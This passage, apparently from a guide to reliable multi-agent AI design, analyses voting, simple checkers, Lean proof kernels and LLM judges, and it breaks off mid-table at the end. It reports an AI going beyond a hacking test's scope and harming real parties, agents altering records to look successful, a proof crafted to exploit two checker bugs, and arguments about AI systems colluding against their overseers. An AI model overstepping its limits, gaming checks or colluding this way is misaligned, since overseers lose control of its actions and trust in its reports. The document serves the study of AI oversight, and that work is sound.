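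Handing over less often is better still in this example. An agent that handles m steps in a row loses about λam/2 per step to the growing material and h/m per step to the handoff. The total loss is smallest at m = √(2h/(λa)), or about 4.5 steps. If extra material doesn't hurt the model, λ is zero and splitting never helps.

Whether it hurts to discard malformed replies, as MAKER does, depends on the task. Anchan and Sen gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got about 5% of the answers wrong regardless of the text's length, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5% as the text grew. At the greatest length, 51 replies lacked the line, and 47 of them still gave the correct number. A rule like MAKER's would mostly have thrown away correct answers here, so designers should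 test it on their own task.

The researchers then had the same model keep the running balance of an account. Some transactions cancelled earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the model had to find the amount in the earlier material or in a note. As the material grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, the failure rate per step rose from 2.7% to 71%. The table compares one agent with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions. It shows how often the final balance was right in 100 trials at each length.

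| Transactions | One agent | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen's formulas, fitted to separate measurements, predicted that the chain would do better at all three lengths. The predicted crossover was at about ten transactions, shorter than any account tested. The result comes from one small model on one task, and the chain still failed on nine in ten of the longest accounts, so splitting alone was far from enough.

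Voting can't repair a bad handoff, because every voter starts from the same incomplete note. Even if all the work between handoffs is perfect, the probability of success can't exceed e^(−h × number of handoffs), where h is the loss per handoff. In the account task, h was estimated at 0.036, though with a wide margin of error. At that rate, a chain with 100 handoffs would succeed at most 2.7% of the time. A chain with a million handoffs would need a loss per handoff of about one in a million or less, which is realistic only if each agent passes on the complete state of the task.

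Dividing a task well can still help a strong model a great deal. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 had to work out investors' transactions from long price tables. Voting over several complete runs scored 57.0. When an expert divided the work so that separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, the score rose to 96.5. Automated methods for organising agents gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. The expert's design hardly helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it failed too often even on the short pieces.

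### When more agents make things worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of single agents and groups. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group, all with the same total reasoning budget. In "independent" groups, agents work alone and the system simply joins their outputs together. In "centralised" groups, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In "decentralised" groups, agents debate with each other, and "hybrid" groups combine a lead agent with some direct discussion.

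| Benchmark | One agent succeeds | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The software and command-line results rest on 20 tasks for each combination of model and structure, so the small differences there mean little. The results at the two extremes, financial analysis and Minecraft, are easier to interpret. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while another independently read the news. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A centralised group split this work among three agents, giving one the recipe, another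 the inventory and a third the crafting, although the first two jobs took almost no work. The agents then used much of their budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised groups. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Based on the published success rates, independent groups failed on 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent, and centralised groups on about 1.01 times as many. The independent groups did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

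Adding agents also tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This pattern matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. The office tasks were an exception, because a single agent succeeded on 62.9% of them and a debating group still did slightly better. The statistical effect behind the threshold was also no longer significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. It therefore seems safer to treat 45% as a warning that there is less to gain from adding agents, rather than as a fixed limit.

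None of this contradicts MAKER, which added agents in a different way. Its model was right on about 99.9% of steps and still gained a lot from voting. Kim and colleagues held the budget constant and had most of their groups exchange messages, whereas MAKER's voting takes about three times as many calls, and its voters never communicate.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when groups should beat one stronger agent on the same budget. They consider yes-or-no tasks and layers of agents, where each agent takes the majority of three reports from the layer below. If the lowest agents are only slightly better than chance, each layer multiplies their advantage over chance by about

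(1 − 2e) × (1.5 − 0.5ρ),

where e is the probability of misreading a report and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. Above 1, the advantage grows from layer to layer until it levels off. Below 1, it shrinks, and a deep enough hierarchy does no better than a coin toss. With uncorrelated errors, the turning point is e = 1/6, which is also the limit von Neumann found for his majority devices. A correlation of 0.3 lowers it to about 13%.

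Tripling the number of agents adds one layer, so a single agent is the better choice if tripling its computing multiplies its advantage by more than a layer would. Even with perfect communication and uncorrelated errors, a layer multiplies the advantage by only 1.5. With a correlation of 0.3 and 5% of reports misread, the factor is about 1.2.

Liu and colleagues tested these conditions only in simulations built on the same assumptions, and their formula describes agents that are barely better than chance. They also prove that a single decision-maker who can read every output does at least as well as any hierarchy. The clearest practical lesson is that layers make sense only when there is too much to read in one place. Votes on small steps are short enough for one program to count them all, so they don't need layers.

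Anchan and Sen compare voting with using the extra computing to let one run reason longer. Each method has a floor, a failure rate below which more computing doesn't help. Voting has one because the runs share some errors. With enough computing, the method with the lower floor fails less often. A designer can estimate both floors by giving the model several times its usual reasoning budget on a sample of steps, then comparing its failure rate with that of a vote over the same number of ordinary runs.

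### Recognising a suitable task

Step-by-step voting suits long, repetitive work with a known procedure, where each step needs a little language understanding and has one correct answer. One example is sorting 50,000 customer letters into fixed categories and updating an account after each one. The model reads the letter and picks the category, code counts the votes and updates the account, and the complete account record goes into the next model call. If a program can carry out a step exactly, it should do so without a model. Writing a market report is a poor candidate because its parts depend on each other and two good versions rarely match word for word.

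Running a few hundred steps several times each gives a first estimate of p and shows whether answers match when they should. It also shows whether some steps are much harder than the rest, but it can't rule out rare steps on which the model is usually wrong. If a random sample of 500 steps includes none of these, they could still make up to 0.6% of all steps, or 300 of the 50,000 letters.

The votes reveal some of these steps during the run. With p = 0.99 on every step and a lead of 4, only about 50 steps in a million should still be undecided after eight votes. If thousands are, the steps vary more in difficulty than the average suggests. The system can stop voting on these undecided steps and pass them to a person or a different model. But when every run makes the same mistake, the vote ends after four calls, as it would on an easy step, so catching the error takes a check other than voting.

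## Choose a structure: a checker simpler than what it checks

A vote fails when most of the voters make the same mistake. A checker can avoid this because it doesn't have to do the task itself. Finding two factors of a 200-digit number can be extremely hard, but a few lines of code can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. The code doesn't do any factoring, so there is no reason to expect it to share the mistakes of whatever found the factors.

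For many tasks, checking an answer is not much simpler than producing it. Checking a market forecast takes about as much knowledge as making one, and a checker with the same knowledge may make the same mistakes. A checker helps most when it works on a different principle from the system it checks and is simple enough for people to examine completely.

### A simple fallback behind a complex controller

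Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, based a system design on this idea in a 2001 paper. A complex, high-performance controller normally does the work, with a simple, highly reliable one as a backup. A safety check monitors the complex controller and switches to the simple one when something goes wrong. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, calls this the Simplex architecture and says it keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

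*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, gives the example of a student, Joe, who must write a sorting program. Joe knows bubble sort, which is slow but easy to write. Quicksort is much faster, but Joe has only a 50% chance of getting it right. A fast, correct program earns an A, a slow, correct one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If Joe hands in quicksort alone, an A and an F are equally likely. If the program runs quicksort, checks the output and falls back on bubble sort when the check fails, Joe gets at least a B.

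The check has to be complete, though. Suppose Joe's quicksort loses every duplicate entry. Its output is still in the right order, so a check for order alone would accept it. The check must also confirm that each item appears as many times in the output as in the input.

The fallback only has to meet the requirements that matter for safety. The University of Illinois slides use power steering as an example. A driver must never lose control of the steering, so there is a mechanical backup, but the backup doesn't have to make steering easy. The main conclusion in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of Sha's paper, is that a system needs a simple, reliable core to secure its critical functions, and that this matters more than how diverse the components are. Sha also argued that splitting a fixed budget among several full versions can make a system less reliable.

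The switch has to come in time, and many of an AI agent's actions are hard to reverse, so it is safer to check an action before it happens. For an agent that manages a customer database, a short program could allow changes to at most 20 records at a time and pass anything larger to a person. This would stop an agent from deleting the whole database, as Replit's did, if the agent had no other access to it. The program doesn't need to understand language, and it works the same way whether the agent overlooked an instruction or disregarded it. It would still allow a wrong change to a single record.

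### A channel that may have no faults

Simplicity also makes it possible to calculate a system's reliability in a way that doesn't work for two complex components. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed the method from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system does much less and is hardwired, with no software.

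For the secondary system, Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely it is to contain any design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect". Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. Then

probability that both channels fail ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

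The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would shut the reactor down anyway. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. Under this assumption, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is the probability that A fails on it and B contains a fault. A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, but a hard demand doesn't make B more likely to contain a fault, because B either has one or doesn't, whatever the demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

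Two failure rates don't multiply this way, because a hard demand does make B more likely to fail, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs.

The bound is an average over our uncertainty about whether B is perfect. If a company uses one complex component and one possibly perfect checker on a million tasks, with the probabilities above, there is a 99% chance that no failure gets past the checker and a 1% chance that up to about 1,000 do. The company can reasonably base a decision on the average of ten failures, but it shouldn't expect to observe that number.

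A safety assessor's estimates of p_A and p_B may also be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could defeat both channels:

probability that both channels fail ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to two in 100,000. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect then lowers the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000, so C limits the benefit of improving B much as the shared fraction limits the benefit of a vote.

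Input data is one such shared cause. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled false spikes in sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, and they point out that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when other parts are diverse. Similarly, if an AI agent and its checker both read an outdated price list, the checker will accept the wrong price.

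The method does not help with a checker that has known faults. Littlewood and Rushby say that one observed failure disproves the claim of perfection, and that the channel then has to be replaced. A language model that misses 10% of bad outputs is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is the failure rate of the component it checks. Such a checker may still be useful, but someone has to measure how often it misses that component's errors.

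The multiplication also assumes that A's failures don't depend on whether B has a fault. A model that looks for gaps in its checker, and misbehaves when it finds one, breaks this assumption.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics provides the clearest example of a simple checker controlling the output of a very capable AI. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, the author writes the proof as code, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The kernel can't find proofs, and checking one doesn't require understanding why the argument works.

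On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read closely. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, is far shorter. A user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) of Lean discussions tentatively put it at about 20,000 lines, or about 1/850 of the proof's length. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the day after the proof's release, reports that both the statement and the proof are correct.

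Because the kernel could contain a mistake, the community also ran other checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the runs. The table combines these records with the communities' statement.

| Checker | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The reference program, in C++ | Accepted |
| nanoda | Written separately, in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes |
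| lean4lean | Written in Lean, closely following the official kernel | Accepted, after five files needed a higher time limit |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted |

The few false alarms were easy to resolve because each program reported why it had stopped. Besides the five files that ran out of time, older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, which protected them from anything malicious in the original files.

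#### When two checkers accepted a false proof

The Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the conjecture, and two proof checkers, Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The old nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug that allowed a wrong name elsewhere. Someone, or some model, had constructed the proof so that the expression the kernel never inspected was one that nanoda would wrongly accept. The nanoda bug was already public and fixed by then. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but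 can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

The failure rate for honest proofs, which would hardly ever trigger two unrelated bugs at once, is weak evidence of how often the checks will fail on a proof designed to exploit both. Littlewood and Rushby's cautious assumption, that an imperfect checker fails whenever it is needed, fits this case better than any measured miss rate.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was harsher about independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel, and compared using them to towing a spare car that then breaks down too. But two days later de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that people had relied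 on, but they show that a second checker can help. It helps less when it shares part of its design with the first. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

Developers responded by trying to make a checker perfect in roughly Littlewood and Rushby's sense. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent, closely supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but it relies on the consistency of set theory, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. Redundancy covers this small, well-defined risk, because the Rust translation, con-ron, uses a different compiler that is unlikely to have the same bug. The proof didn't make con-leche slower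 either. It checks Lean's main library with about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

The threat may not have been very large in practice. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### What a proof check leaves open

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The obvious Lean version of this statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

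A mistake that makes a theorem's statement false is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel works. It is more dangerous to make the statement too easy to prove. If its conditions contradict each other, for example, the theorem is trivially true and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of it.

The statement of the Riemann proof was relatively easy to check because Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained a short definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. The communities put this definition in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Other statements are harder to check. Xena reports that the company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that no one seems to have examined all of them carefully.

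Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and this was true of about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. One paper's main result was a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved everything, but a reader who saw only that a proof "is checked in Lean" could still have been misled.

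A valid check also doesn't show that the explanation accompanying a proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem is still proved. But an AI that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so a mistake in the written version may remain.

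In other kinds of work, the requirements that the checker tests take the place of the formal statement. A program can confirm that a delivery schedule never assigns one driver to two places at once, but if nobody thought to require rest breaks, it will accept a schedule without any. Time spent writing and reviewing these requirements may therefore do more good than a second copy of the checker.

#### Asking for output that a program can check

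Until recently, the main obstacle to proof checking was the labour of writing proofs in a form a computer could process. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Such code can be longer than necessary. People shortened another AI-written proof from 500,000 lines to 200,000, for example. But length matters little if a program checks the proof.

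A buyer can use the same idea without formal logic by asking the model for evidence along with its answer. A model that summarises contracts could attach the exact sentence behind each claim, and a short program could confirm that the sentence appears in the contract. Barring bugs, this catches every invented quotation. The program can't check whether the model understood the sentence, so a person or another model has to do that.

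### When the checker is another language model

A language model can check things that no simple program can, such as whether a summary is fair or a customer's complaint has been answered. But its errors have to be measured in both directions. Let f be the failure rate of the model that does the work, m the checker's miss rate and a its false-alarm rate. Then

failure rate among accepted outputs = f·m / (f·m + (1−f)(1−a)).

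The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs when f is 2%, m is 10% and a is 5%. In the last column, the checker shares half of the worker's blind spots, so it accepts every error of those kinds and misses 10% of the others.

| | Errors all equally visible | Half the errors invisible to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs accepted | 20 | 110 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 180 | 90 |
| Good outputs accepted | 9,310 | 9,310 |
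| Good outputs rejected | 490 | 490 |
| Failure rate among accepted outputs | 0.21% | 1.2% |
| Share of all outputs rejected | 6.7% | 5.8% |

The checker lowers the failure rate by a factor of about nine in the first case but only 1.7 in the second. In the second case, halving the checker's miss rate on the kinds of error it can detect would only reduce accepted bad outputs from 110 to 105.

False alarms are also a considerable burden. In the first case, 73% of the rejected outputs are good. If the worker failed on only 0.1% of tasks, 98% of rejections would be false alarms, and reviewers might stop looking closely.

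#### Measuring shared blind spots

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts the covariance formula for two program versions to a builder and its checker. The share of tasks with an undetected error is the builder's error rate times the checker's miss rate, plus a covariance term. This term is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the tasks where the builder tends to make them. Ghanem argues that two models trained on similar data are especially prone to this, since both may treat the same mistake as normal. Model judges can also favour output from models similar to themselves.

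A simple ratio measures the effect:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the builder's own errors / miss rate on errors from elsewhere.

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the last column of the table, the checker misses 110 of the builder's 200 errors, or 55%. If it misses 10% of the errors people planted for a test, the ratio is 5.5. A buyer who tested the checker only on planted errors would expect a failure rate of about 0.2% and get more than 1%.

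Even the basic miss rate takes a fair number of examples to estimate. If a checker misses 10 of 100 known errors, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%.

Ghanem reports that the AI systems in the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 54 of 63 planted security flaws in software without human help. Together they missed 14%, so each system alone must have missed at least that share. They also found eighteen previously unknown flaws in real software, so they are clearly useful as checkers. But planted flaws provide only the denominator of Ghanem's ratio. No one has directly measured whether models of the same kind fail together when they build, defend and attack software, and Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis.

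Older results suggest caution about a checker's published scores. One code model that Ghanem discusses scored 68% on a popular test of finding vulnerabilities, using a measure that combines misses and false alarms, but about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. In another study, renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's verdict in roughly one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in one in four. Current models may be much more consistent. A buyer can test this by submitting the same output twice with different names in it.

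Using a different company's model as the checker may reduce the overlap, but the two companies may have trained on much of the same data. Ghanem expects more from tools that work differently, such as programs that analyse code by fixed rules, although they help only with the kinds of error they cover. A human checker can also lose independence by reading the model's verdict before forming a view.

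### Retrying until the checker accepts

The simplest way to handle a rejected output is to run the worker again. This works well if every task is equally hard. With the rates in the first column, the system averages 1.07 attempts per task, and 0.21% of the outputs it delivers are bad.

The result is very different if the worker always fails on the same tasks. Suppose it fails every time on 2% of tasks and never on the rest, and each bad output independently has a 10% chance of getting past the checker. If the system retries until the checker accepts an output, all of these tasks eventually produce an accepted bad output, so the failure rate is back at 2%, the same as without a checker.

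The danger grows with each attempt, as the figures for 10,000 tasks show.

| Attempt | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs accepted | Share of acceptances that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 9,310 | 0.2% |
| Second | 18 | 466 | 3.7% |
| Third | 16 | 23 | 41% |
| Fourth | 15 | 1 | 93% |

One retry is probably worthwhile here, because it rescues 466 good outputs and lets through 18 bad ones. By the third attempt, an acceptance is almost as likely to be wrong as right, so it would be better to pass the task to a person or a different kind of component. The system should at least record how many attempts each output took, because earlier rejections are evidence that the accepted output is wrong.

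A real checker's verdicts on repeated attempts are correlated. If it reliably recognises a particular error, it will keep rejecting outputs that contain it, and the only downside of retrying is the extra compute. But a retry usually changes an output's wording, and the results for GPT-4 suggest that this may be enough to change the verdict even when the error remains. Generating many outputs and keeping the one that a judge scores highest carries a similar risk, because it favours outputs that the judge overrates.

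With a perfect checker, retries can't add failures. If an AI submitted a million wrong proofs of a theorem to a faultless kernel, the kernel would reject them all, so the retries would only use more computing. If the kernel instead accepted each wrong proof with a probability of one in a million, the chance that it accepted at least one would be 63%.

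## Ask whether the failures are mistakes or come from the model's aims

A checker's miss rate usually comes from tests on ordinary mistakes, so it can greatly understate how often the checker will miss failures by a model that is working towards something its users don't want. Unlike a mistake, a failure of aim can happen even when the model does exactly what it attempts, because it is attempting the wrong thing. An aim here is a result that the model's behaviour consistently works towards, whether or not the model has anything like a desire.

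A single failure can be impossible to classify, but many failures together often show a pattern. A bookkeeping agent that misreads amounts will report a balance that is too high about as often as too low, while an agent that alters entries until the books match will always err in the direction that makes its work look finished. Counting how many failures made the agent look more successful than it was therefore helps. The count isn't conclusive, because people correct obvious mistakes early and the remaining mistakes tend to look like successes too.

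### Extra copies can add risk

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a failure that came mostly from the model's aims. In one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, which AISI allowed at the time, and ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

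Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On this account, the model pursued its assigned task too far, and the explanation doesn't require a hidden goal.

All 43 runs used the same parameters, so every copy of the model had this tendency, although it showed in only 21% of runs. If the runs were independent, at least two out of three would go wrong about 11% of the time, so a majority vote could roughly halve the failure rate if it came before the agents acted. These agents did the harm while they were working, before any vote could have compared their results. With three of them working side by side, the chance that at least one takes unsanctioned actions is 1 − (34/43)³,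 or 51%. For actions with outside effects, the copies should therefore only propose what to do, and the system should act only after comparing the proposals.

Even then, if the same situation triggers the tendency every time, all three copies propose the same forbidden action and the vote approves it.

### The weakest check matters more than the average

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 tasks. A checker misses 1% of bad outputs on 9,000 of the tasks and 91% on the other 1,000, perhaps because those are in a language it handles badly. Its average miss rate is 10%. The table shows how many bad outputs get through with and without a second checker. The second checker has the same two miss rates, and it does badly on either the same 1,000 tasks or a different 1,000. Within each type of task, the two checkers err independently.

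| Where the model fails | One checker | Two checkers, same gap | Two checkers, different gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all tasks | 10 | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Only in the first checker's gap | 91 | 83 | 0.9 |

The model's failure rate and the checker's average miss rate are the same in both rows, but in the second row nine times as many bad outputs get past a single checker. The number that get past depends on the checker's miss rate on the tasks where the model fails. When failures come from the model's aims, that miss rate can be as high as the checker's worst on any type of task.

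A model that fails less often can therefore be more dangerous. If it failed on only 20 tasks, all in the gap, 18 bad outputs would get through, compared with 10 from the model whose 100 failures are spread evenly.

Failures can collect in the gap even if the model doesn't look for it deliberately. If its developers used a similar checker during training, they discouraged only the failures that checker caught, so the remaining failures are likely to be in the gap. A second checker with the same gap hardly helps, but two checkers with different gaps let through less than 1% of bad outputs even if every failure falls in the first checker's gap.

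### Voting when one member may be an adversary

In October 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined whether a group could be reliable if some of its members might work against it. He hoped to combine many weak AI systems into a stronger one that would oversee the training of the next, stronger generation. Combining systems this way makes failures more common, because one harmful decision can spoil the whole result. He therefore proposed a second step, reliability amplification, which builds a more reliable overseer from several less reliable ones.

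In the simplest version, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Each agent is adversarial with probability ε and otherwise aligned. If all three are aligned, the group acts well. The scheme can fail if two or more are adversarial, which happens with a probability of only about 3ε².

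The hard case is a single adversary among two aligned agents, because the aligned agents may propose different actions and have no majority. Let q be the probability that the adversary's proposal wins in this case. Then, if two adversaries always win,

failure rate = 3ε(1−ε)²q + 3ε²(1−ε) + ε³.

For ε = 1%, this gives:

| A lone adversary wins | Group fails | Redundancy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the group picks at random) | 1.01% | 1.0 |
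| 20% | 0.62% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.32% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 17 |
| Never | 0.03% | 34 |

The last row is the ordinary majority vote. Every row above it depends on aligned agents' ability to recognise good proposals that differ from their own. Christiano argued that any real advantage over chance at this would be enough, because the step can be repeated.

The two steps together work only if the agents are reliable to begin with. Suppose that combining agents makes failures ten times as common, and that reliability amplification then, at best, reduces the failure rate to about 3 times its square. One round turns a failure rate of ε into 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is an improvement only when ε is below one in 300. A failure rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one round, but a rate of 1% rises to about 3%.

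Christiano listed several limits of the scheme. The agents must have roughly equal abilities, since a much more capable adversary could steer the others towards failures too subtle for them to notice. Long tasks are harder than single decisions because choosing one agent's first move may commit the group to a plan that only this agent understands, so the agents would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. Discussion also takes time that the agents could have spent on the task.

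The assumption that is hardest for present systems to meet is that each agent is aligned or adversarial independently of the others. If an input makes an agent adversarial most of the time, voting makes the outcome on that input worse. Christiano treated such inputs as a different problem, called security amplification. If the aim lies in the parameters of a single trained model, its three copies are either all aligned or all adversarial, so the group fails with probability ε, the same as one copy.

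### Would different AI systems cover for each other?

Using different models avoids the problem of identical copies, but only if the models don't cooperate against their users. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can prevent such collusion even among systems far more capable than people. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, repeated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. It compares conditions that favour collusion with their opposites:

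| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems would have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal exposes it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| They can communicate freely | They have only a few limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and they see little |
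| They all know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks the conditions on the right are natural in a well-designed organisation. Several AI systems would compete to propose plans, others would look for faults, people would choose a plan, and specialised systems would carry it out while others monitored them.

Adding critics helps only if they are diverse. If ten critics each have a 20% chance of exposing a deceptive plan and decide independently, the plan escapes exposure 11% of the time, compared with 80% if the critics are copies that all behave alike.

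Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, rejects the idea for very capable systems. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because they could predict each other's reasoning well enough to rely on a deal, while people could not understand them well enough to take part.

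On this view, having different goals does not stop systems from colluding. Suppose systems A and B each value getting their way at 1 and anything else at 0. If people stay in charge, both get 0. If A and B join forces and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, so both gain by colluding. They have no reason to collude only if their goals are exactly opposed, so that each values the other's success at −1 and the coin toss is worth 0 to both. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can set a model's goals anywhere near that precisely with current training methods.

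Drexler replied that ruling out every possible arrangement would take something like a theorem, not just general remarks about clever agents. An example of one group colluding doesn't show that every group would. Drexler also pointed out, in answer to another critic, Nate Soares, that the argument doesn't require weak systems. A very capable model could answer each question separately, with no memory and no lasting goal, which would leave it little opportunity to make or keep a deal.

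Yudkowsky's best answer is that a safe combination doesn't help much if nobody can find it. Developers choose a training process but can't read the resulting goals from the model's parameters. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what they could do to protect the world before stronger systems arrived. Drexler suggested using them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, to build defences early.

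Present evidence cannot settle the part of the dispute about superintelligence. On less capable systems, the two positions are closer than they first appear. Drexler's table is a reasonable checklist for these systems, but many real designs do badly on it. For example, a worker and a checker from the same model family that share a record of their work have most of the features in the left-hand column. Drexler accepted that designers must sometimes treat several copies of a model as a single source of information. Models can also undermine each other's checks without agreeing to, as when the agents in Vaid's experiments began to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

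### Do alignment techniques fail together?

The same question arises for the methods that are supposed to give models the right aims. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to see whether the conditions that defeat one would also defeat the others. They ran no experiments. For each technique, they considered how it works and what earlier studies had found, then judged whether it would have a real chance of failing under each of seven conditions:

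- **Cost:** the technique makes AI so expensive or weak that developers may not use it.
- **Extreme ability:** models become far more capable than people, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models learn to pretend to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique.
- **Spreading misbehaviour:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
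- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
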